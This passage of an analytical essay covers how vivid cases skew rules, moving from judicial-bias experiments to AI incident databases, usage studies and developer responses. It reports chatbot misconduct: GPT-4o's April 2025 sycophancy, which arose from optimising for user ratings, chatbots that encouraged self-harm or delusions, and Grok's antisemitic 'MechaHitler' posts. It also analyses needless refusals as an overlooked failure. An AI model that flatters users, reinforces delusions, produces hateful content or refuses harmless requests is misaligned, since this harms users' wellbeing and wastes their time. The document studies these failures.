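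Anchoring is the pull of an initial figure on later estimates. Schauer cites *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), in which Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges. They described a person severely injured by a truck with faulty brakes and asked how much to award. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the suit for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion was hopeless because the injuries were plainly worth far more, but the judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average among the other judges.

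Other experimenters told people to ignore an anchor, and it still affected their estimates. Sherwin notes, however, that anchoring mainly affects numbers. It could distort a cap on damages, but it is less clear how it would distort a rule about who may sue.

Issue framing happens when emphasis on some considerations leads people to neglect others. Schauer worries that even a judge who deliberately thinks about other cases will look mainly for ones that share the striking features of the first. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) tested something close to this by changing how they described a lawsuit. They asked 231 Minnesota judges whether a city could strip-search every arrestee about to join its jail's general population. In every version, officers had searched the plaintiff by force, found nothing, and left him or her naked in a cold room for two hours.

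Some judges read about a man with a violent record who had attacked a liquor-store clerk with a razor blade. Others read about a 19-year-old student whom police had arrested at a protest over tuition. The plaintiff sued either alone or on behalf of a class of people. These are the shares of judges who ruled against the city:

| How the plaintiff sued | Student | Robber | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
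| For a class | 65% | 51% | 14 points |

The judges had to decide whether the policy was unconstitutional for everybody, so the plaintiff's identity should not have mattered. Reminding them of other arrestees cut the gap by more than half, although the evidence for this is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the judges saw the robber as a typical arrestee and the student as an exception, so thinking about arrestees in general changed their minds only about the student.

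If so, the judges may have replaced one unrepresentative person with another, since most people who enter American jails have not committed armed robbery. The Supreme Court may have done something similar when it settled the question in 2012, in Florence v. Board of Chosen Freeholders. Police had arrested Albert Florence over a fine he had already paid, which made him at least as sympathetic as the student, but he lost five to four. The majority opinion pointed out that Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, had been driving without a license plate when a state trooper stopped him.

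### Judges and the litigants they pity

Wistrich and colleagues used the same method on other legal questions. Each judge read about one of two litigants, and the difference between them had no bearing on the legal question.

| Question | Judges who answered | Ruled for the less sympathetic litigant | Ruled for the more sympathetic litigant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it forgery to paste a fake visa into a real passport? | 491 | 40% (a drug cartel's hired killer) | 56% (a father trying to pay for his daughter's liver transplant) |
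| Can a doctor's statement obtained after an arrest excuse marijuana possession? | 134 | 54% (a 19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend) | 84% (a 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer) |
| Can bankruptcy cancel a card debt that the debtor knew was unaffordable? | 198 | 32% (a spring-break vacation) | 52% (a trip to care for a sick mother) |
| Should a judge exclude drugs found after a doubtful random test at work? | 295 | 45% (heroin) | 56% (marijuana) |

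The first three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The fourth is borderline, and is statistically significant only if one leaves out a group of judges who read a version with less heroin.

The gaps run from 11 to 30 percentage points, so most judges would probably have ruled the same way for either litigant. The questions were also close enough that a judge could defend either answer. In Shahshahani's model, close cases are the easiest to bend, and sympathy would presumably have had less effect where the law was clear.

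Experience did not reliably keep judges from being influenced by who the litigant was. The credit card question went only to bankruptcy judges, who were influenced even though they rule on such debts all the time. On medical marijuana, Canadian judges who specialized in criminal trials treated the two defendants almost identically, but judges in New York City's criminal court ruled for the accountant 81 percent of the time and for the teenager 38 percent. These groups were small, with 36 and 66 judges.

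The evidence is thinnest for appeals judges, who write most of the rules that bind other courts. Wistrich and colleagues gave 60 Ohio appeals judges a version of the strip-search case in which the sympathetic plaintiff was a nun arrested at an antiwar protest. The judges who answered sided with the nun 48 percent of the time and with the robber 63 percent of the time. The researchers expected the reverse, but the difference could easily be chance. With only 53 answers, the test could also have missed a real effect as large as some of those in the table, and some judges may have disliked the nun's politics. Rachlinski suggests in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* that appeals judges might be less susceptible because they work from a written record and don't see the witnesses.

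All of these judges answered questionnaires about invented people. They may have taken less care, or felt less sympathy, than they would in court. In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepts that liking or disliking a litigant can sway a ruling on a purely legal question, but argues that the experiments do not address the wider influence of emotion on judges.

Language models may respond differently. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 federal judges. Both experiments varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the ruling under appeal. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent however sympathetic the defendant seemed. Prompts meant to make it behave more like the judges had little success. The experiment tested only one case and one model,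 which newer models have since far surpassed.

### From a verdict to a rule

These experiments measure who wins or how much they get, not whether a vivid case distorts the rule applied to later cases. A judge can rule for the dying accountant and still write an opinion that does little harm to anyone else.

An experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon, which Rachlinski describes, comes closer. They asked people to judge a libel suit over a message on an Internet bulletin board. The answer depended partly on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper, which would give it more protection from such suits. People tended to rule for the defendant if they had read good things about his character and against him if they had read bad things. They also changed their views about the newspaper comparison to match.

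The comparison with a newspaper is a general proposition, so a court that accepted it because it liked one defendant would also protect defendants it had never met. But participants in the experiment were not asked to draft a rule, and the results can't show which answer would have been better for later libel suits.

Seeing one case at a time can also distort people's judgment of how serious cases are relative to each other. Rachlinski describes a study in which Cass Sunstein and colleagues asked people to set punitive damages for a shocking fraud and for reckless conduct that had physically injured someone. People who saw only one case punished the fraud more heavily, apparently because it seemed bad compared with other frauds, while the injury seemed ordinary compared with other injuries. People who saw both cases punished the injury more heavily. A rule-maker who deals with problems separately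 could similarly misjudge which ones matter more.

These studies can't show how much worse a rule becomes when a judge takes pity on someone, because none of them tested for that distortion directly. A direct test would have some judges write a rule after reading a typical case, others after reading a strange one, and others with no case at all. The experimenter would then apply every rule to the same large set of cases and count the mistakes.

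### What a judge learns from earlier cases

Sherwin agrees with much of Schauer's argument, but she thinks traditional common-law method limits the damage. Before deciding a case, a judge is supposed to look for precedents and, if none applies, for analogies. If an existing rule treats the litigant badly, the judge will usually find at least one earlier case in which it worked well, and may then hesitate to change it.

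Sherwin thinks analogies help judges because searching for them makes a judge read about many situations besides her own. Analogies also tend to produce narrow rules, so a mistake does less harm. But Sherwin doesn't believe that analogies themselves contain much wisdom. Suppose that two people claim the same cave, one because he owns the land above it and the other because he owns the entrance. Earlier courts have given underground minerals to the owner of the surface. Caves and minerals are both underground, but a court needs some purpose for treating them alike, such as the simplicity of one rule for everything under a piece of land.

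Sherwin offers no data, and she concedes that precedent can preserve bad rules as well as good ones. Reading more cases helps correct for the oddities of a single case, but not for a skew that all the cases share, as in the law of police searches.

Precedents also leave judges more choice than one might expect. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, simulated courts that decide whether defendants are liable. Precedent settles a new case if its facts are at least as bad for the defendant in every respect as those of a case that an earlier defendant lost. It also settles the case if the facts are at least as good in every respect as those of a case that an earlier defendant won. Anything else remains open. These were the results after 100 decisions:

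| Number of facts that matter | New cases that remain open |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 2% |
| 2 | More than 20% |
| 3 | Almost 50% |
| 10 | Nearly all |

Real judges can weigh one fact against another, so precedent guides them better than this. But when precedents support both sides, a judge has to decide which comparison matters most, and in Holyoak and Simon's experiment, people's feelings about the defendant affected their reasoning at that step.

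### When rules made in advance fit one event too closely

The alternative to making rules from cases could be worse. Rachlinski compares courts with legislatures and finds that each tends to make its own kinds of mistakes. Suppose an airline did not install a safety device and a passenger died. A legislature deciding whether to require the device would hear about its costs and benefits. A court in a lawsuit might learn the same figures, but it would also hear the family describe their loss, which is harder to forget than a statistic. Legislators are also used to trade-offs because they have to pass budgets.

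A legislature can adopt almost any remedy, so it is tempted to write a law that fits the triggering event too closely. Rachlinski compares this to overfitting in statistics, where a formula with many adjustable parts can match past data almost perfectly, including its random noise, and then predict new data badly.

His main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built over thousands of barrels of chemical waste. In the late 1970s the waste leaked into yards and basements, and Congress responded with the law now known as Superfund. Under that law, past and present landowners, and anyone who had deposited waste at a site, could have to pay for the cleanup however careful they had been. These rules suited Love Canal, where families lived on top of chemicals dumped by a single company that could still pay. At many other sites, some of the companies had gone bankrupt,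 and the remaining ones had to pay the bankrupt companies' share. Cleanup standards suitable for a neighborhood also applied to undeveloped land.

In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous-waste disposal 16th among the country's environmental problems, while the public put chemical waste first. Rachlinski nevertheless thinks Love Canal might have been just what was needed to get Congress to act, but he objects to how it shaped the details of the law. Similarly, a public incident may give an AI developer a good reason to write a rule without being a good guide to the rule's content.

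Courts are less prone to this mistake because they can do little except award money or order a party to do something. They also see the same problem from different sides, since a borrower may sue to recover money from a lender in one case and a lender may sue to collect in another. Appeals courts and courts in other states can reject a bad rule. Rachlinski therefore suggests that courts may handle vivid disasters better, while legislatures may handle slow problems such as tobacco better, which is roughly the opposite of how Americans have divided the work.

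His evidence consists of historical examples and laboratory findings about individuals, and he doesn't compare the quality of court-made and legislative rules on the same subject. In the construction cases, courts in different states also failed to agree on a rule.

### Laws named after victims

Schauer and Zeckhauser extend the argument to any rule that officials write because of a notorious event. American legislatures often name such laws after victims. The Brady Law, for example, is named for the press secretary who was shot and permanently disabled during an attempt to kill President Reagan. An attack on a president is unlike the professional crime and domestic violence that gun control mostly targets.

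Schauer and Zeckhauser suggest that some legislators realize a law is partly misdirected but feel they must pass it because of public outrage. Schauer and Zeckhauser also think that if a legislature passes a law in response to a famous case, it will very likely be one that would have prevented that case.

The public can also draw the wrong lessons from a case. In 2009 a police sergeant in Cambridge, Massachusetts, arrested the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. at his home after a passerby mistook him for a burglar. Some people took the arrest as proof that the police single out Black Americans, while others saw an elite attacking a dedicated officer. Gates was one of the country's best-known Black scholars, and the sergeant taught other officers how to avoid racial profiling. Schauer and Zeckhauser could hardly imagine a less representative case on which to base policy on police stops.

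A verdict can have this effect even if no court announces a rule. After a jury made McDonald's pay a customer burned by its coffee, other restaurants heard about the award but not about the suits that failed or the billions of cups that hurt nobody. A restaurant that knew the true odds might still have served cooler coffee, because the publicity could encourage more people to sue. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee got cooler across the country, though they give no measurements.

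An AI developer, like a legislature, can write rules before anything has gone wrong. After a public incident, though, either may find it hard to adopt a rule that doesn't fix that failure.

Schauer and Zeckhauser admit that their examples may be unrepresentative. They also accept that a rare event should sometimes determine the rule, because restricting many harmless acts may be the only way to prevent a disaster. A strange case behind a law is therefore a reason to check how common and serious the harm is, and how much the law burdens everyone else.

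## How public AI incidents differ from ordinary use

By late 2025, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public collections of AI failures, held only 1,460 incidents in 2026, and those covered every kind of AI system, including self-driving cars. Nearly all chatbot failures must therefore never become public. A developer that revises its behavior rules after public incidents is learning from a small, unrepresentative sample of failures.

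### What makes a failure public

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes six filters that a failure must pass to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the people running the database must pick up the report, and the report must meet their definition of an incident.

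The losses multiply, so moderate differences at each filter produce a large difference overall. Suppose one kind of failure has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50 percent chance. About 53 percent of the first kind get through all six, compared with 1.6 percent of the second.

Severe incidents are more likely to pass almost every filter on the way to becoming public. After a death, relatives, police and sometimes lawyers keep records and talk to reporters, but nobody does this for a poor answer about a tax form. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that collecting incidents favors acute, legally visible and alarming events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

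Novel incidents are also more likely to make the news, so the first chatbot to insult a customer gets more coverage than the thousandth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. The report's guess is that the second effect is much larger.

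A failure that fits in one screenshot spreads easily because strangers can judge it without context. When a chatbot encourages a delusion over thousands of messages, no single screenshot shows the failure, and the public may hear of it only after serious harm, perhaps through a lawsuit.

Reporters also look for a person to write about. Mengesha and colleagues give the contrasting example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. None of them can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the problem.

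Finally, an incident is more likely to be reported if readers have heard of the developer. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook led the companies in the AI Incident Database, with about 6 percent of incidents each. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, found that Alphabet was the only company registered with the US securities regulator that had more incidents than OpenAI. It cautions that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. But companies with more users also tend to cause more failures, so the rankings can't show how much is due to fame.

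If Priest and Klein are right, a driver who was plainly speeding settles, so the disputes that go to trial are mostly those near the legal line. The AI incidents that get publicity, by contrast, are often plain violations, because a reader can see within seconds what went wrong. An answer that gives slightly too much detail about a medicine takes a paragraph to explain and may not seem wrong even then. A developer reading the news therefore learns that its model has done something clearly wrong, but learns little about where to draw the line in doubtful cases.

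On political questions, however, publicity may pick out close cases much as trials do. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that incidents in the media are likely to be surprising or controversial. An answer about abortion or a war can become news because people disagree about whether it was wrong.

### How two databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports, mostly news articles. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other large collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is nearly all automated. The counts below come from Mengesha and colleagues.

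| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports from contributors | A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day |
| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Language models |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) |
| Entries in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

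In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors sent in 84 percent of the 5,866 submissions. Most of them submit reports they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process that begins with a news service grouping articles about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then check the individual articles and can change the first label. The OECD gives two figures for the daily yield, about 10 entries in one place and about 30 in another.

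The monitor is likely to count articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so duplicates account for part of its larger total. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

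The OECD acknowledges that its entries probably represent only a subset of the world's AI incidents. Richards and colleagues say the AI Incident Database is neither complete nor representative. They find that it includes only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, and that almost all of its reports are in English. The two collections probably draw on many of the same news stories, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is complete.

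The number of reports about an incident is also a poor guide to its importance. When Sean McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), he expected heavily reported incidents to be more damaging or more sensational. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident, so the number partly reflects that person's effort.

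Both definitions also require actual or potential harm. A chatbot that refuses a harmless question wastes somebody's time, but it seldom damages anyone's health, property or legal rights, so needless refusals might not appear in either database even if they were very common. A developer that used these databases to check its behavior rules would see many cases where the rules were too loose and almost none where they were too strict.

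### What people ordinarily ask chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of ordinary ChatGPT use. The researchers used an automated system to classify a sample of messages and did not read the messages themselves. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample contained 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, though OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes it as 1.5 million conversations. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3 percent, writing for 28.1 percent and seeking information for 21.3 percent.

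Only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A *Harvard Business Review* article, based on posts in online forums such as Reddit, had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. People may be much more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that fixed their grammar, which would make forum posts another skewed sample of AI use.

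*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic uses to study Claude conversations. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Analysts see the groups but never the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories 94 percent of the time. In a sample of one million real conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10 percent.

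Emotional conversations were a small minority on Claude too. In a June 2025 study that began with about 4.5 million conversations, Anthropic found that 2.9 percent involved emotional support, personal advice or similar needs, and less than 0.5 percent involved companionship or roleplay.

Small shares of a huge population are still large numbers. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how often its users showed signs of a crisis:

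| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people a week. The percentages are shares of users and messages, not conversations. In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

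OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such estimates a lot. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users are in danger, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.15 percent of everyone else. Those errors add about 15 people and double the apparent rate, even though the detector classifies more than 99.8 percent of users correctly.

### What complaints leave out

Any user can rate an answer, but ratings may be no better a guide than press coverage, because some people like answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user ends up with false beliefs, borrowed value judgments or actions that conflict with their own values. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1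 in 1,300 conversations, compared with about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments, but users who had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it still rated their conversations favorably. A developer that relied on complaints would therefore hear least from these users.

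Needless refusals are also easy to miss, because the user can leave without complaining. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation by comparing nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The study covered 15 models in two public collections of conversations. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The rest showed no clear effect. The results include justified refusals as well as needless ones, and they don't show whether a user who left was annoyed or had finished.

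Usage data can show a developer problems that press coverage and complaints would not. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of one million conversations, reduced to about 639,000 by keeping one per user. Roughly 6 percent sought personal guidance. Claude flattered the user or agreed too readily in 9 percent of those conversations, but the rate was 25 percent when they were about relationships and 38 percent when they were about spirituality.

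Anthropic chose to work on conversations about relationships because they produced the most flattering answers in total, about 1,100 of some 3,400 by its figures, although conversations about spirituality had a higher rate of flattery. It wrote training scenarios based on patterns that researchers had found, and the next model flattered users about half as often when they asked about relationships. The test used older conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, so it didn't measure the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

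Usage studies also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues sampled only logged-in adults on consumer plans, while most of the best-known suicide cases involving chatbots concern teenagers. To protect privacy, Clio discards any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts, which can remove the single strange case that a journalist would find.

Outsiders can rarely check the results because a few companies hold the data. In 2026 Anthropic let three research groups each study about 250,000 Claude conversations through its tool. The groups had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that contains more casual and creative use than Claude conversations do. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

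### Twelve incidents and millions of conversations

Mengesha and colleagues compared incident counts with usage estimates for one kind of failure, in which an American user seeks support and a chatbot encourages self-harm or suicide or fails to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
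| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Implied failure rate | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The estimates suggest that the average conversation was getting safer while the total number of failures still rose, because many more people were using chatbots. Someone who followed only the database would instead think that chatbots were rapidly getting more dangerous. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests and general stories.

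The estimated number of failures is probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues calculated it by applying the error rates from OpenAI's tests to all such conversations. OpenAI built those tests from conversations chosen to provoke bad answers, and it says the error rates don't represent average traffic. Other chatbots may also have different users and different failure rates. But even if the 2025 estimate is a hundred times too high, there were still 40,000 failures for 12 entries. The problem has less effect on the estimated fall in the failure rate, provided the tests overstated the rate about equally in both years. Mengesha and colleagues assign a probability of only 59 percent to their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

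### One rule change in two counts

Publicity can mislead a developer about its own rules. Suppose that in a million conversations, a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers and needlessly refuses 50,000 harmless requests. If one in 100 harmful answers becomes public, but only one in 100,000 needless refusals does, the public sees an average of 10 harmful answers and 0.5 needless refusals. Harmful answers then outnumber needless refusals 20 to 1 in public, even though needless refusals are 50 times as common overall.

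The refusal rate of 5 percent is plausible. *PGuard* (2026) tested versions of a safety filter on harmless real-world text requests, and they blocked 3.7 to 5.1 percent on average. But these filters are placed around a model, and a chatbot's own refusals could be rarer or more common.

Now the developer adopts a stricter rule that halves the harmful answers and adds a tenth to the refusals.

| | Before | After | Change |
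|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful answers | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| All needless refusals | 50,000 | 55,000 | +5,000 |
| **All failures** | **51,000** | **55,500** | **+9%** |
| Public harmful answers | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Public needless refusals | 0.5 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| **Public failures** | **10.5** | **5.55** | **−47%** |

The developer sees its public failures fall by almost half, while the true number of failures rises by 9 percent.

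Neither total is enough to show whether the rule is a good one. The rule causes ten extra refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, so it is worth adopting if a harmful answer is more than ten times as bad as a needless refusal. In the public count, the rule prevents five harmful answers and causes only one-twentieth of a refusal, so a developer who relied on that count would adopt it even if a harmful answer were only a fiftieth as bad as a refusal. The public count gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as much weight as a needless refusal, regardless of how bad it is, because it is 1,000 times as likely to become public.

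### Correcting for the chance of being seen

Statisticians can correct a skewed sample if they know how likely each case was to enter it. They count each observed case as one divided by that probability, a method called inverse-probability weighting. If pᵢ is the probability that case i becomes public, the estimated number of cases in the whole population is:

N = Σ 1/pᵢ, summed over the public cases

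In the example, each public harmful answer counts as 100 harmful answers, and each public refusal counts as 100,000 refusals. The expected 10 public harmful answers and 0.5 public refusals therefore give the true totals of 10 × 100 = 1,000 and 0.5 × 100,000 = 50,000. The method works because a case with probability p of becoming public adds 1/p to the estimate if it becomes public and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it adds p × 1/p = 1.

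That is an average over many repetitions, but a developer gets only one, and the number of public refusals in it must be a whole number. If refusals become public independently of each other, there is a 61 percent chance that the public sees none from these million conversations, and the developer estimates that there were none. There is a 30 percent chance that the public sees exactly one, and the developer estimates 100,000. No possible count gives an estimate close to 50,000.

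The probabilities of incidents becoming public are also unknown. If one refusal in 20,000 became public, instead of one in 100,000, the same public count would imply 10,000 refusals instead of 50,000. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of failure that never becomes public.

Publicity also changes over time. Suppose reporters become twice as likely to cover a harmful answer when the new rule takes effect. The 500 harmful answers that remain then produce 10 public cases, as many as before, and the rule appears to have done nothing. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some take a shrinking share, and some come and go. A shrinking share could mean that the problem is fading or only that reporters have lost interest.

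A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by drawing its own sample, because it then sets each conversation's chance of being selected. If it reviews 10,000 of the million conversations at random, each stands for 100. It should find about 500 needless refusals, which gives an estimate of 50,000 with a typical error of about 2,200. It should find only about 10 of the 1,000 harmful answers, so that estimate has a typical error of 315.

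Reviewing a larger share of suspicious conversations makes the estimate for the rarer failure more precise. Suppose an automated filter flags 20,000 conversations, which contain 900 of the 1,000 harmful answers. The developer reviews 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 980,000. Each reviewed conversation then represents 4 conversations if it was flagged and 196 if it was not. With the same number of reviews, the typical error in the estimate of harmful answers falls from 315 to about 150. The sample is far from representative, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the developer knows exactly how the sample is skewed and weights the results accordingly.

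### When a rare case deserves great weight

Even in a correct count, a wasted minute and a death each count as one case. To compare total harm, a developer has to multiply each weighted case by its severity, sᵢ, which changes the sum to Σ sᵢ/pᵢ.

Suppose a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. The 1,000 harmful answers do as much damage as a million refusals, and the 50,000 actual refusals add only 5 percent to that. Harmful answers make up 2 percent of failures but 95 percent of the harm. The stricter rule cuts total harm by 47 percent, as the public count suggested. Publicity is a good guide to harm here because it happens to be proportional to severity. If a harmful answer were only five times as bad as a refusal, the same rule would increase total harm by about 5 percent.

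A developer could also count severity twice. Public cases already overrepresent harmful answers by 1,000 to 1. If the developer then weights harmful answers by another factor of 1,000 because they are so much worse, it will treat them as a million times as important and accept almost any number of needless refusals to prevent one.

The publicity an AI failure gets is only loosely related to its severity. A failure can get more attention because the developer is famous or a screenshot is striking, without being more harmful, while emotional dependence can do serious damage and attract no attention. A developer can therefore justify giving a public case great weight on grounds of severity only if it has assessed the harm itself rather than the amount of coverage.

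Rare failures also deserve a developer's attention because random samples usually miss them. If a failure happens once in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing no example, yet the failure would happen about 1,000 times in a billion conversations. A single news story can alert the developer, who can then search its own traffic for similar conversations to find out how common the failure is.

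## What developers changed after public incidents

A developer can learn from a news story that its model misbehaved and still not know whether any rule was at fault. The model may have broken a sound rule, followed instructions that caused the bad behavior, or faced a situation for which the developer had no adequate rule.

Developers need to write new text if a rule was harmful or missing, but not if the model broke an existing rule, as in the tobacco example. In that case, the incident isn't evidence against the rule, and rewriting it in a hurry may make it worse. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if they can see the rules as they stood before the incident. OpenAI had published its Model Spec, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, had published some of Grok's instructions.

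### A flattering update that broke a written rule

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behavior is usually called sycophancy.

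OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had forbidden sycophancy since at least February 12, ten weeks before the update. Under its section "Don't be sycophantic", a model should give constructive criticism when asked, and the facts it gives should not change with the way a user phrases a question. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. The good answer praises the poem but mentions that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, while the bad answer only praises it.

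The February version of the Spec had one weakness, because it allowed the "white lies" that a good conversational partner needs. But even a fairly mild white lie goes too far in its example, where a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model must not answer that she surely will if the apology is sincere. A rule that forbids even that much comfort does not permit the model to encourage rash decisions. OpenAI issued another version on April 11, and its account of the incident three weeks later still described the Spec as explicitly discouraging sycophancy, so the model's behavior violated an existing rule.

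The flattery came from how the model was trained. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring those responses on several measures, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The measures include whether an answer is correct, whether it fits the Model Spec and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful individually, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

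This can happen without anyone changing a rule. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 points on the main score and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9.

| Weight on main score / user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Honesty |
| 60% / 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattery |

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback for the update's sycophancy. Someone may enjoy praise today and regret next month what it led them to do, and a rating collected today can't capture that regret, however many people give ratings. Ratings also come only from people who choose to click, so OpenAI was learning from a skewed sample. That may not have been the main problem, though, because the small group of users who tried the update before its release also seemed to like it.

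Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the results of its other tests looked good. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

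OpenAI then changed how it releases models but announced no change to the rule. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and hold back a model with a bad personality even if the measurements looked fine. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to elicit them.

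It is hard to tell how much publicity contributed. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, called the flaw a big story and had already heard from several journalists. OpenAI credited its monitoring of early use, which included user feedback. In June 2025, monitoring alone led it to withdraw a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, because automated tools had detected more content that needed flagging.

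Calling this a broken rule also depends on describing the failure as flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode was a response to a later *New York Times* article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". If the failure was that the model reinforced delusions, the written rules covered it less fully. OpenAI didn't extend its section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania until October 2025. A rule against flattery implies that a model shouldn't endorse a delusion, but it gives little guidance on how to answer someone who has one.

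### Instructions that made Grok worse

Grok replies to people on the social network X when they tag it in a post. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were prone to hating white people.

xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May, when an unauthorized edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone could therefore see that on July 6 the company had added a line about political incorrectness. Grok's answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", the line read, provided they were well substantiated. xAI deleted it on July 8, and many observers took it for the cause.

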